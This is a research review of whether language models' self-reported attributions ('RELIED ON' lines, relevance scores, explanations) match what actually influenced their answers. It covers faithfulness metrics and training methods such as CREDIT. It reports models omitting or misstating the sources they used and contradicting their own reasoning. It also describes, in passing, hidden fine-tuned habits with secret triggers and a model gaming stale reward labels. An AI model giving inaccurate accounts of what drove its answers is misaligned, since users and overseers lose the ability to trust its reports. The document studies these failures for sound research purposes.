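The influence rule shows what the model would usually have answered without a piece of information, but not whether the model used that information on a particular run. Zhou and colleagues found an example among the errors of a model they trained with their method, CREDIT. In its reasoning, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and adopted the answer from a web search. Three of the four reruns without the search result gave the same answer, so the rule labels the result non-influential and counts the model's acknowledgment of it as false.

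The instruction to the models leaves room for the same disagreement. Under it, a model should report the information its answer depends on, and reply "none" only if the answer comes from its own knowledge alone. If a model could have given the answer without a suggestion, but the suggestion made it more certain, neither reply fits exactly. Some of GPT-5 mini's false attributions may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction. Most omissions can't be explained this way, because "none" is wrong on either reading if a model gives an answer only when a user suggests it.

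Explaining the rule in the prompt did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told three open models to name a piece of information only if their answer would have been different without it. On a set of 105 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.56, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.80 to 0.76 and a small DeepSeek model's fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers did not try this wording on the commercial models.

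Which definition is better depends on the user's purpose. The analyst who mentioned that a firm's sales grew by 8% wants to know whether the model would have reached that figure if she hadn't, so the influence rule suits her. But a hospital that has to find out whether a model drew on a confidential note can't settle the question by removing the note and finding that the answer stays the same.

### From trivia to long documents

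Trivia questions suit the influence rule unusually well. Each suggestion names one short answer, so it is easy to check whether the model adopted it, and deleting the suggestion leaves a complete question. A sentence in a patient's file may not name any diagnosis, and deleting it can change the meaning of the next sentence. Long documents also require many reruns. At four reruns per sentence, a forty-sentence history would need 160 for a single answer, and more to find sentences that affect the answer only in combination.

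The typical error may also differ between user suggestions and documents. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B was tested on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. It named 6% of the suggestions that influenced its answer and 1% of those that didn't. Zhou and colleagues also gave it 200 science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer. It credited the passage in 98% of the cases where the passage influenced its answer and 65% of the cases where it didn't. This is one small model, but the result suggests that models that seldom credit a user's remark could still credit documents too freely. Their training may have taught them to cite documents but not casual remarks.

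The task is more like reading a file when the model has several sources to choose from. When a prompt contained two pieces of information with conflicting answers, the three open models scored between 0.61 and 0.67 without training, and an attribution counted only if it named the right source. Khan and Bhuyan's results also vary with the material. The planted words moved only 2.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations on a dataset with web passages and longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the passages or the answer length made the difference.

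The financial adviser task of Pawar and colleagues more closely resembles a patient's file, but each report had to name exactly three factors, whereas a "RELIED ON" line can name any number of sentences or none. None of the studies described here checks such a line about a long file by deleting each sentence of the file.

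## Whether stronger labels mean stronger influence

A "RELIED ON" line either names a piece of information or leaves it out, but many relevance labels come in degrees. These labels are calibrated if stronger ones correspond to greater influence on the answer. Deleting a sentence marked "high" should then change the answer more often than deleting one marked "low", and deleting one marked "irrelevant" should hardly ever change it.

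### Counting changed answers

To check whether stronger labels mean stronger influence, a tester collects labels from many cases, deletes each labelled sentence on its own and counts how often the answer changes for each label. If it changes for 60% of the "high" sentences, 20% of the "low" ones and 5% of the "irrelevant" ones, a reader can use the labels to judge influence. If the shares were 22%, 20% and 18%, a reader would learn almost nothing about influence from the labels. The tester can't call 60% too low for "high", however, because the word doesn't stand for any particular share.

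Numerical scores allow a stricter test if the prompt defines the score as the probability that deleting the sentence would change the answer. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups sentences with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the share that proved influential, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (sentences in group / all sentences) × |average score − share influential|

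The table shows an invented example with 200 sentences, of which 40 are influential.

| Score | Sentences | Influential | Share influential | Gap | Weight × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.18, which means the scores are always too high, by an average of 18 percentage points. The tester could correct them by replacing 0.9 with 0.5, 0.5 with 0.25 and 0.1 with 0.05, but would have to confirm the new values on fresh cases. With only 40 sentences in the top group, chance alone can easily move its share by 8 percentage points.

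Many importance scores aren't probabilities, so they have no expected calibration error (ECE). In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), a model picks the economic topics that matter for a prediction and gives them weights that sum to 100, so two topics that could each reverse the prediction might get 50 apiece. ChatGPT's scores for words in film reviews measured sentiment, and they took so few values that a tester could sort the words into only a few groups.

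### Confidence in the answer

Most calibration research measures whether a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, not whether its relevance labels match what influenced those answers. A model can report 95% confidence in "kidney" without indicating which sentence produced that answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt that elicits the important words, in order, and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply, but the confidence applies only to the answer.

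Results on answer confidence therefore can't stand in for results on labels. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), models' stated confidence in their grades had an average ECE of 0.142 for large models and 0.197 for small ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives reason to doubt that rescaling would repair relevance scores. On a dataset about formality, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.316, and four methods of rescaling cut it to between 0.04 and 0.06. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was still about 0.25 afterward, and a model that always answered "50%" would get exactly 0.25. The rescaled confidence was therefore nearly calibrated but still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

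An explanation can also help adjust confidence in an answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tried this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model now of historical interest only. They used worked examples in the prompt to teach it to explain its answers. On simple puzzles about who knows whom, a program checked whether the two facts in each explanation appeared in the text. If not, the program rejected the answer and moved to the model's next candidate. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

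On e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, they used a softer version:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p holds the model's probabilities for the three possible answers, and v is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the first sentence of the pair. W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 65.4% when the adjustment used only p and 59.4% with no adjustment.

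The method rewards explanations grounded in the text, whether or not the model used the passages they mention. If the model explained "kidney" by correctly quoting the old blood count, the explanation would pass the check and raise confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

### Ranking and threshold

Labels can fail in two ways that need different fixes. The model may rank the wrong sentences highest, or it may rank them correctly but mark too many or too few as relevant.

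Suppose two sentences in a forty-sentence history are influential. The model gives them its two highest scores but marks the top twenty sentences as "high", so 18 of its 20 marks are false attributions. A stricter instruction about when to use "high" could fix this. But if the two influential sentences had ranked 15th and 30th, no threshold would separate them from the rest.

AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen influential sentence has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-influential one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table of 200 sentences, AUROC is 0.78 both before and after the tester corrects the inflated scores, because the correction doesn't change their order. Giving every sentence a score of 0.2 would reduce the ECE to zero and AUROC to 0.5.

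In their 2025 study of verbosity, Siegel and colleagues adapted AUROC to prose explanations, which either mention a word or don't. In their inserted-word test, they asked models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they measured the shares of influential and non-influential words that the model mentioned. Plotting these two rates against each other gives a curve, and the area under it is the score, called F-AUROC. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Training models to follow instructions gave users control over the length of explanations but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates.

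The same approach would work for relevance labels. A tester could ask once for only the sentences that decided the answer and once for every sentence that may have contributed, then check whether either instruction gives an acceptable balance.

### What a disclosure is worth

Someone who reads "RELIED ON: your suggestion" wants to know how likely it is that the suggestion changed the answer. This depends on the two rates and also on how common influential suggestions are. Let p be the share of suggestions that are influential, t the share of influential ones that the model names, and f the share of non-influential ones that it names:

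probability of influence, given a disclosure = t × p / [t × p + f × (1 − p)]

Take the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for closing lines, and suppose that 20% of suggestions are influential. That is close to the 21% they found for Qwen3-8B on 500 trivia questions. For GPT-5 mini, which named 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of the others, the calculation is

0.71 × 0.20 / (0.71 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.80) = 0.142 / 0.662 = 0.21

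A disclosure raises the probability from 20% to only 21%. For GPT-5.5, with rates of 55% and 23%, it is

0.55 × 0.20 / (0.55 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.80) = 0.110 / 0.294 = 0.37

Even for the model with the best balanced accuracy of the eleven, a disclosure would be wrong more often than right.

The 20% assumption favors these two models, because only about 8% of suggestions influenced them in the test. The next table uses each model's own share instead and adds Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely names suggestions.

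| Model | Influential suggestions named | Others named | Probability of influence after a disclosure, if 20% are influential | Share influential in the test | Probability at that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 21% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 37% | 8% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 56% | 4% | 16% |

At equal shares, a disclosure from Claude Opus 5.5 is the strongest evidence of influence. It raises the probability of influence from 20% to about 56%, though this figure is rough because the published rates are rounded. When the model names nothing in its closing line, the probability falls only from 20% to 19%, because the model leaves out nine in ten influential suggestions.

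Long documents make the problem worse. If one sentence in a forty-sentence history is influential and a model labels sentences at GPT-5.5's rates, a sentence it marks has only a 6% chance of being the influential one.

### Effects of different sizes

All these calculations treat influence as yes or no, so, like flip rate, they can miss a large shift in probability that leaves the answer unchanged. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore measured the size of the shift by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after a change, P and Q:

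TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For the woman with a urinary infection, deleting the old blood count lowers the probability of "kidney" from 0.70 to 0.20 and raises that of "bladder" from 0.30 to 0.80, so TVD is ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. TVD is 0.15 for deleting the sentence about the missing fever, 0.05 for the dipstick result and 0.02 for the symptoms. TVD has no sign, so the missing fever counts as influential even though it made "kidney" less likely. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) also ignores the direction of the change when it measures the influence of single prompt words, using the absolute change in the response's average log-probability per token.

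The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the correlation, over many examples, between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the changed word. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions carry no information about impact. On the four sentences of the woman's case, a label that marks only the old blood count would score 0.97, while the doctor's choice of the symptoms and the missing fever would score −0.50.

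Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models with the CCT after giving them 20 examples with human-written explanations. As in their later study, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and they used the chat version of the largest model to filter out most of the insertions that made no sense. In one example, adding "joyous" before "horses" changed the model's probabilities by 0.7, and the explanation included the word. The table gives the results for the largest model when it answered before explaining.

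| Dataset | Answer-changing words missing from the explanation | CCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI, pairs of sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA, common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE, choosing the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA look best if we count only omissions and worst on the CCT. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words, influential or not.

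Scores based on omissions can also be high because answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that counts a failure only when a change to the input changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. If 1.4% of changes to the input affect the answer, a model that never mentions them still scores 98.6%.

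Correlation has a weakness of its own, which Siegel and colleagues worked out in the 2025 study. They replaced TVD with a plain yes or no for whether the answer changed, and the simpler score still explained 92% of the variation in the CCT. It depends on the two mention rates, t and f, and on k, the number of influential changes divided by the number of non-influential ones:

correlation = √k × (t − f) / √[(t × k + f) × ((1 − t) × k + 1 − f)]

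If a model mentions 55% of influential words and 23% of other words, the correlation is 0.33 when half the inserted words are influential, 0.28 when 20% are, and 0.09 when 1.4% are, even though the model behaves the same way in all three cases. In practice, only 1.4% of the insertions on ComVE changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models in the study. When influence is that rare, mentioning harmless words lowers the correlation far more than omitting influential ones, so concise explanations seem more faithful than comprehensive ones. F-AUROC avoids this distortion because it uses the two mention rates, which don't depend on how common influential words are.

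### Concepts instead of words

Random adjectives are a long way from the facts in a patient's file. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whole concepts, such as a patient's vital signs. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one of them removed or changed. The model under test then answered each version 50 times, with explanations. Every concept gets two numbers:

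- The causal effect is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the rewritten question, P′, and to the original, P. KL divergence is Σ P′(y) × log[P′(y) / P(y)] over the possible answers y.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.

Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. KL divergence gives large shifts more weight than TVD does. In the woman's case, the KL divergence is 0.53 for the old blood count and 0.06 for the missing fever, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio for TVD is about three to one.

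Matton and colleagues used 30 questions that invite social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model comes out ahead on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order proves little.

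One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had a causal effect of 0.07, and mentioned her refusal of treatment 96% of the time, with an effect of 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32. The most frequently stated reasons were among the weaker influences, and the score for this question was −0.27.

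A model can score high despite a serious omission. One of the social bias questions asks which of two volunteers, one rich and one poor, is incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because it always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37). Their wealth had an effect of 0.28, but only 2% of explanations mentioned it.

Correlation also ignores how large the effects are, so it can't show calibration. If explanations cited one concept 90% of the time and another 50%, and the true effects were both tiny but ranked in the same order, the correlation would still be perfect. For Claude on the same question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03, yet the score was 0.45. With effects this similar, most of that score probably comes from the statistical model, which pulls each question's result toward the average for the dataset.

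### Direct tests

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closest to a direct calibration test. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They named the attribute that had mattered most, and in a fresh conversation they scored each attribute's decisiveness from 0 to 1. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute, then used those weights to infer which attribute drove each new choice.

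The regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models' behaviour was fairly systematic. The attribute a model named matched the estimated driver 61.0% of the time, and the attribute with the strongest score matched it 61.3% of the time, which means the scores identified the estimated driver no better than asking for one name.

The models did recognise attributes that were obviously irrelevant. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug attributes with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named it as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases. A distracting sentence in a patient's file is harder to dismiss because it looks like medical evidence.

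These figures cover only the top-ranked attribute, so they don't show whether hiding an attribute scored 0.9 changes more choices than hiding one scored 0.5. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) has a similar gap because it correlates the weights that models report with weights estimated from their choices, and doubling every reported weight would leave the correlation unchanged.

Calibration therefore seems to be the least measured property of relevance labels. None of the studies described here reports an ECE for relevance scores or what share of the sentences with each label were influential. MedPAIR already has labels at three levels, but Hao and colleagues deleted the "low" and "irrelevant" sentences together, so their results can't show whether the "low" sentences mattered more than the "irrelevant" ones.

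## Training models to report what they used

Researchers can use removal tests to train a model's relevance labels as well as to grade them. They can delete a piece of input from thousands of prompts, record when the answer changes, and train the model to label its input accordingly. If its labels then match the results of new removal tests, the model may have learned either to use information about itself or to guess from the text which pieces matter.

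An outsider can also guess which parts of the input a model used. A doctor who had watched a model misdiagnose twenty patients might notice that extreme laboratory values often sway it, and predict that the old blood count would sway it in the case of the woman with a urinary infection. Such guesses are useful as long as the model behaves as usual, but they fail when a kind of sentence that seldom matters changes an answer. Readers need the label most in those cases.

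### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to its own behaviour if it can predict that behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. The test takes four steps:

1. Record how model A responds to many inputs.
2. Train A to predict its own responses from these records.
3. Train model B to predict A's responses from the same records.
4. Compare the two models' predictions for new inputs.

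If B predicts A as well as A predicts itself, then A's predictions needed nothing beyond the records. If A does better, B may just be a poor learner, so the researchers should also reverse the roles and have both models predict B.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models could predict their own behaviour on hypothetical inputs, for example whether their reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. When the researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. This worked on simple tasks, but the researchers found no such ability on more complex tasks or on tasks that differed from the training examples.

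Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's knowledge can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives to sentences. If a model had access to that knowledge when answering questions, its reply to "Is this sentence grammatical?" should match its own probabilities better than it matches those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. They found no evidence of this.

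Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues only prompted theirs. Song and colleagues also used a much harder comparison, a nearly identical model. Such a model can use its own behavior to predict the other's, so a model needs quite specific information about itself to do better.

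Plunkett, Morris and colleagues took another approach in *Self-Interpretability*, the 2025 study of reported weights. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between different flats, different loans and so on according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much quiet counts compared with natural light. The models reported these preferences with some accuracy, though common sense can't reveal random preferences. Training on correct reports improved their accuracy, even for kinds of choices not covered in the training. This is evidence that a model can describe its general policy. A relevance label has to be more specific, because a model's tendency to give weight to laboratory values doesn't show whether one old blood count changed one answer.

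### Predicting an answer without the hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the privileged-access test to predictions about the effect of removing part of the input. They took multiple-choice questions, added a hint that named one of the four options at random, and recorded the target model's answers with and without the hint. They then trained an "explainer" model to predict, from the question and the hint, whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and what the target would answer without it.

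The target model stayed fixed during training, so a model explaining "itself" was a retrained copy explaining the original. The table shows the results in both directions. The F1 score averages the scores for changed and unchanged answers.

| Target | Explainer | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Whole prediction correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 58.1% |
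| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 56.7% |

Training was essential, because without it Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and had an F1 score of 44.4. After training, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access. But a relevance label only has to indicate whether the answer would change, and on that question Llama's lead in explaining itself was less than 3 points. The results for the two targets also aren't directly comparable, because the hint in Qwen's prompt simply gave an answer, while the hint in Llama's gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question".

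The advantage may not require any view of the model's internal workings. A copy of Qwen can ignore the hint, answer the question itself and check whether its answer differs from the hinted option. This works well because the copy makes the same factual errors as the original, whereas Llama makes different ones. In the woman's case, a copy could work out that it would diagnose a bladder infection without the old blood count, and conclude that the count had mattered. That would be a good way to produce labels, but it amounts to simulating another run of the model.

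Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that an explainer's similarity to the target model matters more than whether the two are the same model. They trained explainers to describe what particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as city names. On a scale of 0 to 100, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The difference between the two Llama models was not statistically significant, so the predecessor explained the target as well as the target's own copy did. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their internal activity resembled the target's. The hint experiment didn't include a closely related model, so it can't show whether Qwen would have passed the stricter test that Song and colleagues used.

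### Learning to name the most influential word

Training can also target the labels directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* used Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are based on the now outdated Llama 2. The researchers blacked out each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own answer. They then trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one.

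The 7B and 13B models classified the sentiment of short social media posts as positive or negative. Before training, removing the word the 7B model named changed its answer in 12.0% of cases, compared with 30.0% after training. For the 13B model, the share rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. These figures are low because most posts contain no single decisive word. Even the words that the researchers had found by testing every word changed the answer in only 34.2% of a sample of training cases for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. The trained models therefore came fairly close to what one-word labels can achieve on this task.

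Training on correct classifications alone left the shares almost unchanged, so the improvement was not just a side effect of learning the task. Some of it carried over to other tasks. After training on sentiment, the 13B model's share rose by 7.2 percentage points on an entailment task and 4.4 points on news topics. Models that had learned to name the influential word also became better at blacking it out and at rewriting the text to reverse their own answer.

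But the training may have made the models' answers less accurate. After the models learned to name influential words in news headlines, the 7B model's accuracy in classifying headlines fell from 75.0% to 53.2%, and the 13B model's fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. The researchers nevertheless report no significant drop in accuracy. The 7B model's labels for headlines also became less faithful, with the share of decisive words falling from 24.8% to 19.9%.

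### How CREDIT works

CREDIT, the training method developed by Zhou and colleagues, avoids teaching new answers. It keeps the answer a model has already given and corrects only the closing "RELIED ON" line:

1. The model receives a question with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a closing line.
2. The model answers the same question four more times without the information. The influence rule turns these answers into a label of influential or non-influential, and the researchers drop unclear cases.
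3. A program replaces the closing line with one that matches the label. It leaves the reasoning and the answer as they were.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected replies.

Suppose a user adds "I think it's a kidney infection" to the woman's file, and the model answers "kidney" and ends with "RELIED ON: none". If all four reruns without the remark give "bladder", the program changes the line to name the user's suggestion and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If three or four of the reruns also give "kidney", the program keeps "none" because it is correct.

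No human has to label anything, and the same four reruns work for every kind of information attached to a question. Zhou and colleagues used user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results from a tool, and answers from another AI, which gave them 27,498 training examples for Qwen3-8B. The table compares CREDIT with other methods on user suggestions for 105 new trivia questions.

| Method, all on Qwen3-8B | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
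| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Removal criterion stated in the prompt | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Acknowledgment trained into the reasoning, scored in the answer | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Acknowledgment trained into the reasoning, scored in the reasoning | 20% | 32% | 0.74 |
| CREDIT with the closing lines shuffled between examples | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

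Shuffling kept the format of the closing lines but broke their link to what had influenced each answer. The shuffled version scored no better than chance, so CREDIT's gain comes from the labels, not from practice at writing the line. Two more training runs with different random seeds reached 0.87 and 0.90.

CREDIT also improved three other open models. Qwen3-14B rose from 0.80 to 0.90, though this gain is borderline because there were so few questions. Two small DeepSeek models rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85. On the 1,708 questions that Zhou and colleagues also gave to frontier models, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.53 to 0.79. The best frontier model, which was not trained with CREDIT, scored 0.66.

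For the reasoning method, Zhou and colleagues used the same examples but inserted a sentence into the reasoning acknowledging that the suggestion was shaping the answer. The model learned to write such acknowledgments but still closed with "none". The training examples kept the model's original closing lines, many of which were wrong, and this may have caused the problem. But when the researchers excluded those lines from the training signal, the result was almost the same, with 0.73 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the answer.

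Training on the answer and closing line without the reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which was at least as good as training on everything. Training on the closing line alone failed because the model left the final answer out of 109 of 120 test replies.

### Guessing from agreement

A simple rule, naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, scores between 0.76 and 0.89 across models and question sets. It works because models seldom give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. On the trained Qwen3-8B's answers to the 105 questions, the rule scored 0.99 when the suggestion was wrong but only 0.58 when it was correct, because the model could often answer correctly without it. CREDIT scored 0.88 when the suggestion was wrong and 0.83 when it was correct, so it had learned to do more than check for agreement.

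The model may still have learned to recognise hard questions, which an outsider could also do. Zhou and colleagues tested this on answers that agreed with the suggestion. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's closing line raised this to 0.87. When the classifier also knew whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91 without the closing line, and adding the line raised this by only about 0.03. An outsider who knew the right answers could therefore predict most of what the closing line reveals.

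The trained model also makes more mistakes about what it used when it is unsure of its answer. Across several kinds of information, when all four reruns gave the same answer, it wrongly credited 16% of the pieces that agreed with its answer but had not influenced it. When only three reruns gave the same answer, it wrongly credited 40%. The model seems able to detect roughly whether it needed the information, but it does so least reliably in borderline cases.

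Zhou and colleagues claim only that the closing lines are accurate. To show that the model introspects, they would need cases where nobody could predict the influence from the information supplied. They also report no comparison with a second model trained on Qwen3-8B's labels, which would test for privileged access.

For a user, the source of the accuracy may matter less than the error rate. In one of the remaining errors, the user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model agreed and closed with "none", although it had answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four reruns. Rerunning the model is the better option when possible. A single rerun without the suggestion reproduces the influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly optimistic because that rerun also helped to determine the label. CREDIT needs no extra run, which is an advantage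 when a prompt contains many pieces of information.

### Information the training did not cover

The next table shows how well Qwen3-8B's closing lines work for different kinds of information. "Question metadata" is a tag before the question, presented as holding the verified answer, and "claimed expertise" is a user's claim to be a professor in the field. CREDIT's training did not include either of these or system-prompt notes.

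| Kind of information | No training | Trained on user suggestions only | CREDIT, trained on four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting tool outputs, because it learned to choose between naming "your suggested answer" and writing "none". In a separate check, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output had influenced its answer. A user who saw how well this model reported suggestions would have had good reason to trust its "none" about a search result, and would usually have been misled.

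Models trained on four kinds of information carried some of the skill over to new kinds, but the gains depended partly on the wording. When Zhou and colleagues rephrased the information, the gain shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 for metadata and from 0.11 to 0.08 for claimed expertise.

Reporting of system-prompt notes barely improved under any wording. Extending the instruction to cover system prompts raised CREDIT's score only from 0.63 to 0.66. When a note stated the answer as context, the trained model almost always followed it, even when the note was wrong, but named it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer.

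The model sometimes omits a source that it identified in its reasoning. One question asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a metadata tag gave the answer as Fidel Castro. The model had answered "Leon Trotsky" in every rerun without the tag. With the tag, it named the tag as its source at the end of its reasoning, but then replied "Fidel Castro" and "RELIED ON: none". CREDIT made such contradictions more common. When the reasoning contained a draft of the closing line, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of replies after training, compared with 2% before.

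Results for passages are more encouraging for anyone who wants labels for documents. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited 65% of the passages that made no difference on the science questions with misleading passages. After training, it credited between 21% and 38% of them, depending on the random seed, and still named 86% to 92% of the influential passages.

Prompts with two conflicting pieces of information were harder. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. But the trained Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8 to 9% of the cases where it was the influential piece.

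In research on a different kind of self-report, a trained report failed badly on some new cases. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to get models to describe hidden habits from their fine-tuning, such as switching to French after a secret trigger. They tested an existing add-on that other researchers had trained on a collection of models with known habits. It revealed some of the new models' habits every time and others never. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of the replies described a habit that the model didn't have. When Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate add-on for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data, the add-ons detected all seven habits they tested.

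### Rewarding faithful explanations

CREDIT shows corrected examples to a model. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write several explanations and makes the better ones more likely. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used this method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into a question. The explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

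They balanced the data so that half the insertions were influential. Without balancing, a model could earn most of the reward by never mentioning anything. Zhou and colleagues had this problem when they tried a similar reward on unbalanced data. About 79% of their training replies were non-influential, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. They draw no conclusion about the original method because their version also differed in other ways.

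Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion influenced a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. After training, the correlation for random words rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and for biased hints it rose to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If half the insertions were still influential after training, a correlation of 0.664 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83. That is close to CREDIT's results, but Cheah and colleagues used different questions and free-text explanations, whereas CREDIT used a fixed line.

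Separate versions of the models, trained to answer a yes/no question about whether the insertion had changed their decision, learned to detect influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations. Similarly, CREDIT's comparison model acknowledged suggestions only in its reasoning. In both studies, the models reported influence mainly where training had taught them to. The paper prints the same two correlations for biased hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for both the yes/no versions and the reinforcement learning versions, which may be a copying error.

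The gains may also overstate how much the explanations improved. Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the model changed. They point out that the model could raise its score by changing its decisions to fit the old labels. Their descriptions of the evaluation conflict, since one says it used the trained model's current decisions and another says it used the original ones. CREDIT's evaluation avoids outdated labels by measuring influence again for each trained model.

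The skill carried over well to new question sets but poorly between random words and biased hints. Llama did best, reaching a correlation of 0.178 on biased hints after training only on random words. Training it on biased hints didn't carry over to random words, and neither direction worked for Qwen. Training also made explanations shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, which reduces false mentions but leaves a reader with less to check.

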